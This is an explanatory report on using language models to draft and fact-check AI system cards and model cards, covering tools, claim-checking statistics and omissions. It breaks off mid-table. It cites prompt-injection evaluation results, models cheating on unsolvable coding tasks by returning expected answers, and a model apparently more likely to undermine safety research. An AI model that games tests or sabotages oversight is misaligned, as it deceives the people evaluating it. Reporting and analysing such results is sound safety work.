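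*Auto-BenchmarkCard* (Hofmann, Vejsbjerg and colleagues at IBM, AAAI 2026) describes a system that documents benchmarks. It starts from a benchmark name supplied by the user, which avoids much of this search. The software looks up the name in a catalogue and follows the links to the benchmark's repository and paper. A language model then fills in set fields such as purpose, methodology and limitations, and another tool adds possible risks from a standard list.

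The system next splits the card into small statements, retrieves evidence for each, and scores how well the evidence supports it. A score near 1 means strong support, near 0 means contradiction, and around 0.5 means the evidence is inconclusive. Fields with low scores go back to a person, or to a model that rewrites them using only the relevant evidence. Hofmann and colleagues expect the rewrite to be more accurate than the original, but they report no measurements of the system.

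They give a good example of what their check would miss. If a benchmark is mainly in English and Spanish, with some questions about Portuguese, a card that lists only "Portuguese" as the language would pass, even though it omits the two main languages. The virology sentence that hides the missing baseline has the same fault.

### What "over half fully correct" means

*Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) presents MCTidy, which rearranges an existing model card into a standard template, and MCGenie, which writes a new card from a model's files. The paper reports that over half of MCGenie's cards for 48 Hugging Face models were fully correct.

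The 48 were well-documented projects. Toma and colleagues started with the 1,000 most popular of about 944,000 models and kept those with an English card of at least 1,000 words. They dropped modified versions of other models and kept one model per organisation. They then deleted each model's card and gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the remaining readable files, along with the research paper if there was one. Gemini had to use only these files, cite a source for everything, and write "Insufficient information" where the files didn't contain enough.

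Two language models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then judged whether each subsection was wrong, and GPT-5 decided where they disagreed. Of the 48 cards, 26 (54%) had no subsections judged wrong, and the other 22 had one to three each.

"Fully correct" therefore means that no two jurors agreed on an error. One juror was the model that had written the cards, and no person confirmed the verdicts. Whole repositories were too long for some jurors, so Toma and colleagues gave the jurors only the files that each card cited. This meant the jurors could not detect contradictions in uncited files.

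The scoring also didn't penalise omissions, so a card with "Insufficient information" in every box would count as fully correct. MCGenie left the training datasets blank in 17 cards, compared with three of the human-written originals, and the licence blank in 25, compared with 14 of the originals. It also filled some gaps that people had left. For example, it described how the developers had prepared their evaluation data in 28 cards, compared with 12 of the originals.

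About 60% of the errors were claims that didn't match the source the card cited, such as a wrong dataset size or learning rate. Another 23% were unsupported inferences. In one case, MCGenie inferred from a model's name which language it specialized in. The remaining 17% were citations the jurors couldn't verify, in some cases because the researchers had removed the file.

Some of the apparent errors came from the sources. MCGenie wrote that OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper takes sound in 80 frequency channels, citing the paper, but the configuration file for that version lists 128. For the language model BLOOM, it gave a vocabulary of 250,880 and cited both the configuration file, which lists that number, and the paper, which lists 250,680. When two records conflict, a drafting model should report the conflict to staff rather than choose one itself.

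### Similar text, wrong facts

Toma and colleagues also report a mean similarity of about 0.9 between MCGenie's cards and the human-written ones. To calculate it, a small model converts each document into a list of numbers, or vector, so that texts with related meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. The similarity of vectors *a* and *b* is the cosine of the angle between them:

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

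A value of 1 means that the vectors point the same way, and a value near 0 means that the texts have little in common. Two cards for Whisper cover the same model, task and training method. If one lists 80 channels and the other 128, they differ by a single number among thousands of words, so their vectors are nearly the same.

Another of their experiments shows that a similarity of 0.9 guarantees little. For the 26 models with a research paper, they had MCGenie write the card again without the paper. The new cards had a median similarity of 0.91 to the old ones, although 23 of the 26 no longer named any evaluation dataset. Some of the most similar subsections tended to be empty in both the human and the generated cards.

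Counting shared words is no better. Zhang and colleagues used ROUGE-L, which measures how many words two texts share in the same order. On dataset cards, Mistral-Small-24B had the highest overlap with the reference cards, 0.270, but averaged only 3.26 out of 5 for quality. The model with the highest quality score, 4.30, had an overlap of 0.246. For the virology record, either measure would score "41 of 60" and "14 of 60" as almost identical.

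### Five measures of quality

MetaGAI is a test set of 2,541 cases, each combining a paper, a code repository and a Hugging Face page about the same model or dataset. Zhang and colleagues built a reference card for each case from all three sources, while the models being tested wrote their cards from the paper alone. Judges scored each model-written card from 1 to 5 on five measures, which the virology record can illustrate.

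| Measure | What it covers | A failure on record VIR-07 |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Whether the sources support every statement | "Well above the level of human experts" |
| Relevance | Whether the text keeps to its subject without padding | A paragraph on the history of virology |
| Accuracy | Whether numbers, names and other technical facts are true, judged by knowledge of the field | Repeating a typing error that was already in the record |
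| Consistency | Whether the parts of the card agree with one another | 68% in the table and 86% in the summary |
| Usefulness | Whether the text is specific enough to help someone decide how to use the model | "The model has some knowledge of virology" |

A draft can be faithful to the test records and still be inaccurate, because the model may copy a mistake from a record. Only someone who knows the test is likely to notice.

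Three language models scored a sample of 500 cards from each model tested. Two doctoral students scored 100 of the reference cards, but none from the main test. The students' scores were only moderately correlated with each other (0.44). Scores from the Llama and Qwen judges tracked either the stricter or the more generous student's scores reasonably well. Scores from the third judge, GPT-OSS-120B, had almost no correlation with one student's (0.09) and a weak correlation with the other's (0.19), but they counted equally in the average.

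Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct came first, with a score of 4.55 for model cards, ahead of GPT-5-Mini at 4.28. The test may have favoured it, because the same Qwen model had selected the evidence for the reference cards and a larger Qwen model was one of the judges.

Zhang and colleagues measured completeness separately, as the share of the reference card's filled fields that the new card also fills. For model cards, the winner filled 79% of these fields and GPT-5-Mini only 22%. Their quality scores were fairly close, so a developer who looked only at those would miss this gap.

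Zhang and colleagues' results show that a model can stay close to its sources and still leave out a fifth of what it should report. The results don't support the fundamental trade-off they describe between faithfulness and completeness, since the winner had the highest score for both. Giving the winner all three sources instead of only the paper changed each student's ratings by about 0.02 points. Their conclusion that the model has trouble finding scattered information in long documents is plausible, but the ratings covered the five measures above, none of which counts missing fields.

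### One writer or several

To build the reference cards, Zhang and colleagues had three small models each draft every field, with a supporting quotation and a confidence level. A larger model then compared the drafts with the sources, removed claims about the wrong model, and either picked the best draft or merged several.

Much of the apparent benefit of editing may have come from the editors being larger models than the writers. The students' average rating was about 4.07 for cards from either of two editors, and 3.34 for the longest unedited draft. On the same 100 cards, Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, which is also larger than the writers, averaged 3.91 working alone from the paper, closing about three quarters of that gap.

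The two editors seldom combined drafts. One picked a single draft for 95% of the fields and the other for 80%, so the extra writers mostly gave the editors more drafts to choose from.

Agreement between writers doesn't necessarily mean that a claim is true. Zhang and colleagues found that the three drafts were most alike in fields such as ethical considerations, where the sources contained little useful information and the models used similar stock phrases. If three models all write that a virology score "highlights the need for continued monitoring", their agreement probably doesn't support the claim.

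For a system card, using one strong writer and then a checker with access to the records seems a better use of resources than using several writers. Several drafts make more sense for passages that interpret results, where staff may want to see different readings. No one has compared the two arrangements on safety documents.

### Fixed fields and free prose

A model has less room to invent when the fields it fills in are narrow. *DeXposure-Claw* (2026) tightly restricts what a model can write in financial supervision. Ordinary software calculates the risks in a network of cryptocurrency services and puts the alerts, possible losses and uncertainties into a structured file. A language model receives only this file and drafts a ticket for the supervisor. It must choose one of four actions, from "Monitor" to "Contingency", name the services concerned, and give reasons that cite fields of the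 file by name. It drafts each decision three times, and the software measures how far the drafts agree on targets and severity. The ticket goes out only if it passes separate checks.

A system card could treat scores the same way. The model would write "the average score was" followed by a reference to a field in VIR-07, and software would insert the number. This would prevent the model from mistyping the number, though the model could still describe it badly.

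MCTidy's errors also fit this pattern. The system only had to move existing text into a template, yet Toma and colleagues found invented or misread content in 147 of 1,440 subsections. The citation details had no such errors, and the contact details had one. The subsections on intended users and ethical considerations had the most, with 15 cases each across 48 cards. MCTidy tended to extend a short list of users to "researchers, developers, businesses, and educators". In ten cards, it copied the template's description of the ethics section as if it were content.

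When there is nothing to put in a free-text box, the model may make something up. Toma and colleagues told the model to write "Not available" in such cases, and it often did, but it followed the instruction least reliably where a plausible sentence was easy to write.

Fixed fields also lose information. MCTidy kept a median of 94% of the facts in the original cards, but only 48% in the worst case. The lost material included practical tips and developers' reasons for running an evaluation. Material that didn't fit any field went into a section for additional information, which took up about a tenth of a typical card and often held images that belonged elsewhere.

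Publishing the evidence without rewriting it also isn't enough. Liu and colleagues used the retrieved passages as the answer, unedited, and GPT-3.5, acting as judge, found a rewritten version easier to understand at least 94% of the time. It is sensible to put counts, versions and test conditions in fields, and to explain in prose what the results mean. A rule that certain fields must appear in the prose would keep the draft from leaving out the missing baseline, and a developer could later use the same rule as a reward in training.

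### From public papers to private records

The generators of model and benchmark cards described so far all worked from public material that people had already written up. Das, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) worked in conditions closer to those of writing a system card. In *Evidence-Grounded LLM-Assisted Android Mobile Forensic Reporting*, they had three models write forensic reports on mobile phones from structured records. They told the models to use only the supplied evidence, give a reference for each finding and state where the evidence was insufficient.

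In one case, three models each wrote a report from 2,192 records in a public dataset. The researchers split the reports into 547 claims and checked each by hand. The records supported 416 claims (76%), 125 lacked adequate support, and six contradicted or overstated the evidence. All three reports included all 27 required facts, so a developer who checked only for coverage would have found no problems.

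Gemini gave valid references for 168 of the 189 claims that needed them and Qwen for 145 of 189, while Llama gave none for its 135. A reference can cite real evidence under the wrong number, which needs a correction, or cite evidence that doesn't exist, in which case the claim may have to be removed.

The other case is more worrying for safety documents. It used 65 records from the phone of one of the researchers, who had decided in advance that none of the records justified a reportable finding. The models still wrote 65 claims. After setting aside 17 that had no factual content, the researchers found support for only eight of the remaining 48. A model asked to write up a failed safety test could also make unsupported claims, so the specification should allow a one-sentence section reporting no finding.

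These figures come from one report per model and case. The Llama model had only 8 billion parameters and the Gemini model was a lightweight version, so a laboratory's best model would probably do better, but by an unknown amount. A developer would have to estimate the error rate on its own drafts.

System cards are also harder to write than model cards, and a better model won't fully solve this. A research paper makes drafting easier because its authors have already chosen and explained the important results. Without the paper, MCGenie often couldn't produce anything about a model's evaluation. A system card usually has no such paper to draw on, only logs and transcripts, so somebody has to decide which of ten thousand conversations matter. Each test team could help by writing a short note on what it found and what surprised it, and storing the note with the record.

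Experts may also disagree about what a result means, as the three chemists who rated Mythos 5.1 did. Checking a configuration file can't resolve their disagreement the way it can resolve how many channels Whisper uses. MetaGAI's editor had instructions to reduce the drafts to one to three sentences of direct facts, and an editor with similar instructions could easily replace the chemists' ratings with an average. The record should keep each rating with its reasons, and the draft should report the disagreement.

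Confidential evidence limits who can check the draft. MCGenie used a jury of models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. A laboratory is unlikely to send its logs on biological weapons to a competitor's model, so it would probably have to rely on staff with clearance or on its own models, which may rate text from their own model family too highly.

Finally, MCGenie's accuracy may partly reflect memorization. Toma and colleagues deleted the cards of 48 popular models from the files, but Gemini 2.5 Pro was probably trained on many of those cards. It could not have memorized the results of an unreleased model, but it might use scores it memorized from that model's predecessors, which would fit into the same sentences. A developer could test for this by changing the 41 in a copy of VIR-07 to 23 and asking for a new draft. If the new draft still describes a strong result, the drafting model isn't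 writing from the record.

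## Checking that each statement is true

A model that drafts from evidence records can still write false statements. Das and colleagues checked forensic reports by hand and found a claim accuracy (the share of claims that the records support) of only 76%. A developer has to check a system card claim by claim to measure its accuracy and improve it before publication. Staff split the text into claims, match each to its record, recompute the numbers, check the model names and settings, grade any errors by severity and correct them.

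### One result, claim by claim

The next two sentences contain at least six claims. In September, Anthropic reported that prompt injection attacks on Fable 5.1 in computer use succeeded in 0.07% of attempts with extended thinking on. It called this comparable to the 0.18% for Opus 5.

| Claim | What to compare it with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker made 2,800 attempts on each model | 14 scenarios × 200 attempts | Correct |
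| 0.07% succeeded against Fable 5.1 | 2 ÷ 2,800 = 0.0714% | Correct |
| 0.18% succeeded against Opus 5 | 5 ÷ 2,800 = 0.1786% | Correct |
| Extended thinking was on | The settings in the run's logs | Outsiders cannot check |
| Fable 5.1 gave the responses | The model that answered each request | True of about 90%; Opus 4.8 answered the rest |
| The two results are comparable | A statistical test | Correct, as shown below |

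Each claim has to make sense by itself. A checker can't verify "The success rate was 0.07%" unless the claim also specifies the model, the type of task, the thinking setting and whether the injection probes (filters that scan incoming material for hidden instructions) were on.

The checker should open the record that the draft cites, not search for any record that agrees. A long card has hundreds of percentages, and many of them recur. In the July card for Opus 5, for example, Anthropic also gives 0.18%, but as the success rate of attacks on coding tasks with probes on. A checker that searched for "Opus 5" and "0.18%" could match the computer-use claim to the wrong test and pass it.

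The way staff split the text into claims also affects the score. A paragraph with one false comparison and nine trivial facts has a claim accuracy of 90%, and adding ten more trivial facts raises it to 95%. Developers should therefore report the number of serious errors beside the percentage.

### Arithmetic that outsiders can repeat

Some checks don't require access to the developer's logs. In the September coding tests, the fallback model gave 95% of Fable 5.1's valid responses. Anthropic says attacks succeeded on 9.77% of those responses and on none of the rest. Multiplying 95% by 9.77% gives an overall rate of 9.28%. The published rate is 9.26%, and rounding can explain the difference.

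Another score in the same card doesn't quite fit the apparent number of runs. Anthropic used 112 harmful computer tasks to test whether models would refuse them. Mythos 5.1 refused 85.71%, which is 96 of 112. For Sonnet 5, Anthropic averaged the results with and without thinking, which would make 224 runs if each task was run once in each setting. The published rate is 84.68%, but 189 refusals out of 224 would be 84.38% and 190 would be 84.82%. Two failed runs would explain the figure, since 188 of 222 is 84.68%. Repeated runs or a different averaging method might also explain it. The score is probably fine, but the evidence record should include the count that produced it.

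Brown and Heathers (2017) introduced this kind of check in *The GRIM Test* and applied it to averages in psychology papers. Of the 71 papers they could test, 36 had at least one average that was impossible for the stated number of participants. Software can run the same check on every percentage in a system card in seconds.

Comparing cards can also turn up discrepancies. In July, Anthropic described a prompt injection benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. In September, Anthropic said it had added nine scenarios and 670 attacks, for totals of 37 and 1,804. The scenarios add up, but the attacks come to 1,800, not 1,804. The 670 may be rounded, or Gray Swan, which runs the benchmark, may have changed the older set. A checker should ask the team which explanation is right and should not change either number without asking.

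### Seven successes in fourteen scenarios

The claim that Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 are comparable needs a statistical test. If the two models were equally vulnerable, each of the seven successful attacks would be as likely to be against one model as the other, like a coin toss. A split at least as uneven as five to two occurs in 58 of the 128 possible sequences of seven tosses, or 45% of the time. The data therefore give no good reason to think the models differ, and Anthropic was right to attribute the gap to noise.

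The coin-toss calculation wrongly treats the attempts as independent. Attempts in any one of the 14 scenarios share a task and a hiding place for the malicious instruction, so if one attack works there, similar ones probably will too. All five successes against Opus 5 came from a single scenario, so the attacker may have found the same weakness five times.

A simple remedy is to work out the success rate in each scenario and treat the 14 rates as the data. If *s* is the standard deviation of those rates, the standard error of their average is:

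SE = *s* / √14

For Opus 5, one scenario had a success rate of 2.5% (5 of 200) and the other 13 had a rate of zero. Grouping the attempts by scenario gives a standard error of 0.18 percentage points, as large as the overall success rate. Treating all 2,800 attempts as independent would give 0.08 points, which makes the result look more than twice as precise as it is. For Fable 5.1, whose two successes came from different scenarios, both methods give about 0.05 points. These figures are rough because there were so few successes.

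Grouping can also make a difference look real when it may not be. With thinking and probes off, Anthropic reports success rates of 3.57% against Opus 5 and 4.86% against Sonnet 5, which work out to 100 and 136 successes. A standard test that treats the attempts as independent gives a p-value of about 0.02, which many writers would call significant. But the attacker broke four of the 14 scenarios for Opus 5 and seven for Sonnet 5, and a test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.44. The second test is too cautious because it ignores how often each scenario broke. To settle the question, we would need the number of successes in each scenario, which Anthropic did not publish. An evidence record should therefore store results by scenario as well as in total.

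### When the record is wrong

A claim can match its record and still be false. For example, Gray Swan found that the runs labelled "without thinking" in earlier cards had used adaptive thinking, in which the model decides how much to reason. Anthropic explains that the default had changed so that its latest models used thinking unless the tester explicitly turned it off, and the test software had left the setting blank.

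A checker comparing the July text with a record labelled "without thinking" would have found no error. The success rates for computer use with probes off changed between the cards.

| Model and label | July card | September card |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, with thinking | 0.54% | 0.18% |
| Opus 5, without thinking | 0.39% | 3.57% |
| Sonnet 5, with thinking | 2.25% | 2.25% |
| Sonnet 5, without thinking | 6.04% | 4.86% |

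The two cards don't support the claim that the labelling error hid a ninefold increase in Opus 5's vulnerability, because the September tests also included the fallback model for the first time. Opus 5's rate with thinking changed too, even though the error had not affected those runs. A reader therefore can't separate the effect of the fix from the effect of the fallback.

The comparison within the September card is more useful. Five attacks succeeded against Opus 5 with thinking on, and 100 succeeded with thinking off. In July, the two settings had looked about equally safe. A customer who relied on the July figures and turned thinking off to save money could have taken on a risk that the card did not show.

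Evidence records would be more reliable if they stored both what the tester asked for and what happened in the run. For example, the software could record how much reasoning text each response contains and flag any run labelled "without thinking" that contains some. It could also log which model answered. These steps wouldn't catch every bad record, so someone who knows the test should still read a few raw transcripts.

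### What Anthropic has had to correct

Anthropic's changelogs, the lists of corrections at the front of its system cards, show what kinds of error get published. The table draws on six cards dated from May 2025 to June 2026. The changelogs do not record whether a person or a model made any of the errors. The severity grades are only suggested. An error is severe if it could change a conclusion about risk or which model looks safer, moderate if it misleads readers about a result, method or promise, and minor otherwise.

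| Type of error | Example | What to compare | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong score | Opus 4 card: a cheating rate of 5% should have been 19% | Raw counts | Severe |
| Summary contradicts the body | Fable 5 card: alignment risk "low" in one place and "very low" in another | Approved verdict | Severe |
| Misattributed quotation | Mythos Preview card: the words came from Opus 4.6 | Model name in the transcript | Moderate |
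| Mislabelled figure | Fable 5 card: "Mythos" instead of "Fable" on figures in three sections | Model name in each run | Moderate |
| Wrong test set | Opus 4.5 card: a chart showed public test scores instead of semi-private ones | Name of the dataset | Moderate |
| Wrong setting | Opus 4.8 card: "a 1M token limit" should have been "an unlimited token budget" | Run settings | Moderate |
| Method the run did not use | Fable 5 card: a grading change that came after the published runs | Version of the grading code | Moderate |
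| Outdated source | Mythos Preview card: findings from an old version of a report by Eleos AI Research, an outside group | Latest version of the source | Moderate |
| Inexact paraphrase | Opus 4.6 card: a commitment about "frontier models" lost the word "frontier" | Original wording | Moderate |
| Slightly wrong score | Opus 4.6 card: 70.7% should have been 70.6% | Raw counts | Minor |

Three of the six cards had a wrong model name somewhere, making this one of the most common errors in the changelogs. It is also one of the easiest to prevent, because software can compare every name with the run record. The changelogs are not enough to estimate an error rate, because they include only the mistakes that somebody noticed and Anthropic chose to list. A typing error is also much easier to notice than a wrong grading method.

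Two errors can make each other worse. In the first version of the Opus 4.5 card, Anthropic plotted scores from the public test set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. The card also falsely assured readers that the model had trained only on the public training set, when its training data had drawn on both public sets. Anthropic replaced the chart with scores from a semi-private set that it had not used for training.

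After correcting a number, a writer also needs to check any sentences that depend on it. The wrong score in the Opus 4 card came from a set of coding tasks that a model could not solve honestly. Anthropic measured how often each model cheated, for example by writing code that just returned the expected answer. When the prompt told the models not to cheat, the published rates were 5% for Opus 4 and 10% for Sonnet 4. The corrected rates are 19% for Opus 4 and 7% for Sonnet 4, so Sonnet 4 did better. But the old caption, still under the corrected table, says that Opus 4 performed best and suggests that it may be easier to steer. It also says the prompt cut cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. In the corrected table, both models cheated 51% of the time without that prompt, so the reductions are about 2.7-fold for Opus 4 and 7.3-fold for Sonnet 4.

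The outdated caption contains neither 5% nor 10%, so a search for the old numbers would have missed it. If the working draft had attached a record number to every claim, a search for that record number would have found the caption. The search has to cover conclusions like "performed best" as well as copies of the figure.

Corrections can also be wrong. In February 2026, Anthropic restored the word "frontier" to the Opus 4.5 card's description of a promise to write sabotage risk reports for certain future models. The change was meant to match the original wording, which limits the promise to frontier models that "clearly exceed" Opus 4.5's capabilities. The corrected description still leaves out "clearly", which makes the promise sound slightly broader than it was. The Fable 5 changelog places a correction about the BenchCAD test in Section 8.15.4, but the card's table of contents lists BenchCAD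 as Section 8.16.4. It makes sense to put every correction through the same checks as the original text.

Some revisions follow from new evidence. For the Opus 4.6 card, Anthropic ran a better detector for cheating on BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. The detector flagged three more answers in the best single-agent run, and Anthropic marked all three wrong, which lowered the score from 83.97% to 83.73%. In the run where several agents worked together, it flagged 11. Anthropic removed the leaked answers and reran those problems. Eight were still correct, so the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. Both scores fell by 0.24 points, but Anthropic reran the flagged problems only for the multi-agent run, and a careful writer would mention that when comparing the two scores.

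### Automatic claim checkers

Software can recompute a percentage or compare two model names, but it takes a language model to judge whether a record supports a sentence such as "the model offered few new ideas". Researchers have been building claim checkers for this purpose since 2023.

*FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) introduced one of the first methods for checking each statement in a model's writing. The researchers had language models write short biographies, then split each biography into "atomic facts", statements that each contain a single piece of information. The score is the share of those facts that Wikipedia supports. ChatGPT scored 58% when people checked the facts. The researchers then automated the process, using a model to split the text, a search tool to find relevant Wikipedia passages, and a model to check whether the passages support each fact. The best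 automatic version came within two percentage points of the human score.

That small error is in the overall score, which can hide mistakes about individual claims. If a checker passes ten false claims and rejects ten true ones, the mistakes cancel out and the score is exactly right. This is acceptable for ranking models, but the editor of a system card needs to know which claims are false, so all twenty mistakes matter.

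*Long-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes SAFE, a checker that uses Google Search instead of Wikipedia. SAFE rewrites each fact so that it makes sense alone, searches for evidence over several steps and then gives a verdict. Its verdicts matched those of paid crowd workers on 72% of about 16,000 facts. The researchers examined 100 of the disagreements and judged SAFE right in 76. This does not show that SAFE would beat a specialist, since it was compared only with crowd workers. SAFE cost less than a twentieth as much as they did. It would be a poor choice for an unpublished system card, because the web has no record of the tests and the search queries could reveal confidential findings.

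A checker for system cards needs to compare a claim with a supplied document. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024) built a small model for this in *MiniCheck* and trained it on artificial examples, including claims that it could verify only by combining several sentences. They measured its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of supported claims a checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims it rejects. The model scored about 75% across a collection of datasets, roughly matching GPT-4 at about one four-hundredth of the cost. A larger successor, Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B, scored 77.4%.

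Some of the remaining errors are in the benchmarks, not the checkers. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) examined examples from 14 fact-checking benchmarks in *Verifying the Verifiers* and found that about 16% were ambiguous or had the wrong label. Removing or fixing these examples changed the ranking of the checkers. A low score on these benchmarks can therefore understate how good a checker is. They also found that leading general-purpose models were among the best checkers when the prompt included a few worked examples.

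The closest parallel to checking a system card comes from medicine. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) split summaries of hospital stays into simple statements and had a model compare each with the patient's notes. Like test logs, these notes are private, long and sometimes contradictory. The model agreed with the clinicians' combined verdict up to 92.7% of the time, while individual clinicians agreed with each other at most 88.5% of the time.

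Even this result needs care, because a checker can have high overall agreement and still be poor at detecting false claims. If 97% of a card's claims are true, a checker that approves everything will be right 97% of the time and find no errors. Checkers also do much worse on hard cases than on average ones. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) collected summaries on which popular detectors disagreed, and even the best detectors were right only about half the time.

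To see what these rates would mean in practice, suppose a card has 600 claims, 18 of them false. A checker that is right 77% of the time on true and false claims alike would catch about 14 of the false claims and miss four, but it would also flag about 134 true ones. Staff would have to review about 148 flags to find the 14 errors. A checker that is right 92.7% of the time would catch about 17 errors and wrongly flag about 42 true claims, few enough for staff to review in an afternoon.

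None of these rates comes from a system card, and a laboratory in late 2026 would have stronger models than these studies used. The laboratory can measure its own checker's detection rate by planting errors in a copy of a finished card. These could include errors like those in the changelogs, such as swapped model names, wrong settings, a score from the wrong test set, or a caption that no longer fits its table. If the checker found 54 of 60 planted errors, its detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 80% to 95%. Some of the planted errors should be subtle, or the measured rate will be too high.

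It also helps to have the checker quote the part of the record that supports each claim, so a person can confirm the verdict quickly. Ordinary software should check the numbers, names and settings before they are passed to a language model. Neither the software nor the model will detect what the card leaves out, so finding omissions requires a separate check that starts from the evidence.

### How much a clean sample rules out

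People still need to check some claims by hand, including some that the automatic checker passed. Suppose a card has 600 claims, and staff pick 100 at random and find no errors. It would be wrong to conclude that the card has none. If a share *p* of all claims were false, the chance of finding no errors in 100 would be about (1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰. The highest error rate that the sample leaves plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this chance 5%:

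(1 − *p*)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

If a random sample of *n* claims contains no errors, the upper limit on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by *n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a sample of 100 claims from a card of 600, the limit is about 3%, or about 18 false claims in the card. An exact calculation gives a slightly lower limit of 16, because the sample covers a sixth of the card.

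If reviewers overlook one error in five, the upper limit for a clean sample rises from 18 errors to about 22. If they find one error in the sample of 100, the upper limit on the error rate is about 4.7%, or 28 errors across the card, including the one they found.

The staff should draw the claims one at a time from the full list. Errors cluster, as the successful attacks did, so a sample of ten pages with ten claims each would be more convenient but less reliable. One mislabelled run can make a whole table wrong, and a sample of ten pages could easily miss that table. The calculation doesn't account for errors in the records. A random sample of the July card's claims could have turned up no errors while every "without thinking" figure for the Claude 5 models was wrong.

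Sampling becomes inefficient when the standard is high. To be 95% confident that fewer than six of the 600 claims are false, reviewers would need to check a sample of 235, nearly two fifths of the card, and find no errors. They would do better to check every claim where an error could be severe, such as risk verdicts, safety comparisons and descriptions of safeguards, and to sample only the rest. If the first group has 150 claims and reviewers find no errors in a sample of 100 from the other 450, about a dozen of those 450 could still be false, but these errors are less likely to change what readers conclude about the model's safety.

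## Checking for omissions, weak conclusions and usefulness to readers

A system card can mislead readers even if every statement in it is true. Researchers at Simula found an example in Anthropic's June card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The UK's AI safety institute had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research, meaning to work against attempts to test its behaviour. The model had also got worse at resisting prompt injection and at handling the risk of self-harm. Anthropic reported these setbacks but gave them little prominence, beneath a reassuring headline. The researchers call this the clearest sign that the company presented the model as better than the evidence shows. They found comparable setbacks in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

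All of this would pass a claim-by-claim check, so staff also need to start from the evidence, or from the decision a reader needs to make, and check the text against it.

### A list that nobody can quietly shorten

Coverage is the share of the findings a developer ought to report that appear in the card:

coverage = findings reported ÷ findings that belong in the card

The hardest part of measuring coverage is deciding which tests to count in the denominator. If staff take the list from the finished draft, coverage will always be 100%. If they draw it up after seeing the results, they may be tempted to leave out a test that went badly.

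The remedy proposed here is to settle the list before drafting starts. It would contain every test in the test plan and every incident in the incident log. A cancelled test would stay on the list, and the card would explain why it was not run. Staff would add new incidents as they happened, and anyone who removed an item would have to sign for the removal and give a reason.

Developers should calculate coverage both for the whole list and for the unfavourable items alone, because overall coverage can be high even when much of the bad news is missing. Suppose the list has 38 planned tests and 12 incidents, and the draft covers 46 of these 50 items. Overall coverage is 92%. If ten of the 50 items are unfavourable and all four missing items are among them, coverage of the unfavourable items is only 60%.

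The list also needs the warnings from the previous card, because these can disappear without anyone deciding to drop them. Stein-Perlman (2025) gives an example in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic wrote that it considered its version of LAB-Bench, a biology benchmark, saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. For the Claude 4 models, it reported that scores were below the threshold and did not repeat the warning. Simula likewise found that Anthropic had stopped disclosing some details about contamination (test material leaking into a model's training data). Anthropic still disclosed more about it than OpenAI or Google in the cards Simula compared.

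Staff also have to agree on what counts as reporting a finding. A finding should count as covered only if readers can learn the result and the conditions that produced it. Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber risks but, according to Stein-Perlman, did not share the results, so that statement should get no credit. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 did "generally" better than Claude 3.7 Sonnet on all three ranges used for simulated network attacks. The older model had passed two of the three, so readers needed to know whether Opus 4 had passed them all.

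General standards can supply part of the list, but they can't include one developer's incidents. Reed and colleagues used STREAM to find gaps in three reports on biological tests. It is reasonable to have a model check the draft against the list, because it can look for one specific item at a time and either quote the passage or write "absent".

### What readers meet first

A complete system card doesn't help readers much if the bad results are on page 180. In its May card for Opus 4.8, Anthropic reported how often a persistent attacker could hijack the model while it operated a computer. With safeguards and thinking on, an attacker allowed 200 attempts succeeded in 57% of scenarios, compared with 14.3% for Opus 4.7 and 21.4% for Mythos Preview. These percentages are consistent with 8, 2 and 3 scenarios out of 14.

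Anthropic disclosed the setback and noted that safeguards could close the gap. One outside reader objected that the card gives the result too little attention and that the safeguards had not closed the gap on this test. Chance could explain some of the rise from two successful attacks to eight, since there were only fourteen scenarios and a test that treats the two models' results as independent gives a p-value of about 0.05. Even so, a customer would want to read about a possible fourfold increase early in the card.

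Developers could check whether a system card gives setbacks less prominence than improvements by recording where each finding first appears. If nine of 12 improvements appear in the executive summary but only one of six setbacks does, somebody should explain why. There may be a good reason, such as the setbacks being tiny.

The choice of which true number to print matters as much as its position. Stein-Perlman describes a Google DeepMind test of AI research skills on which the company first reported a score of about 0.15. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts, and got about 0.72. If a model has a 15% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in eight attempts is:

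1 − (1 − 0.15)⁸ ≈ 0.73

The score can therefore jump by that much without any change in the model. The lower score applies to a user who tries once, and the higher score to one who can try repeatedly and recognise a good answer. Readers assessing danger usually need the higher score.

Asterisk's *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* gives an older example, Google's language model PaLM. Prompting a model to work through intermediate steps usually improves its answers, but PaLM often did worse when prompted this way. Someone who relied on the press release could have concluded that PaLM was better than the earlier GPT-3.5, though PaLM is now generally considered worse for most uses. The article cautions that exaggerated claims need not be deliberate, because it is hard to know how well a model performs.

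### Writing out the argument

Many conclusions in these documents are hard to check because the developer doesn't explain how the results lead to them. This is Stein-Perlman's main complaint about the reports of spring 2025. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of helping novices create known biological threats. It reported four tests of o3. The model matched or beat experts on three and did well enough on the fourth that OpenAI said the test was approaching saturation. OpenAI did not explain why it concluded from these results that o3 could not yet help novices in this way, or what result would have shown that it could. Google DeepMind drew a similar conclusion about Gemini 2.5 Pro and also did not say what would change that conclusion.

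A good way to find the gap is to write the argument out as premises, evidence and conclusion. Anthropic did not produce a new risk report for Opus 4.8, on the grounds that the model "does not advance the capability frontier beyond Mythos Preview". Written out, with the missing step added, the argument looks like this:

| Part | Content | What could break it |
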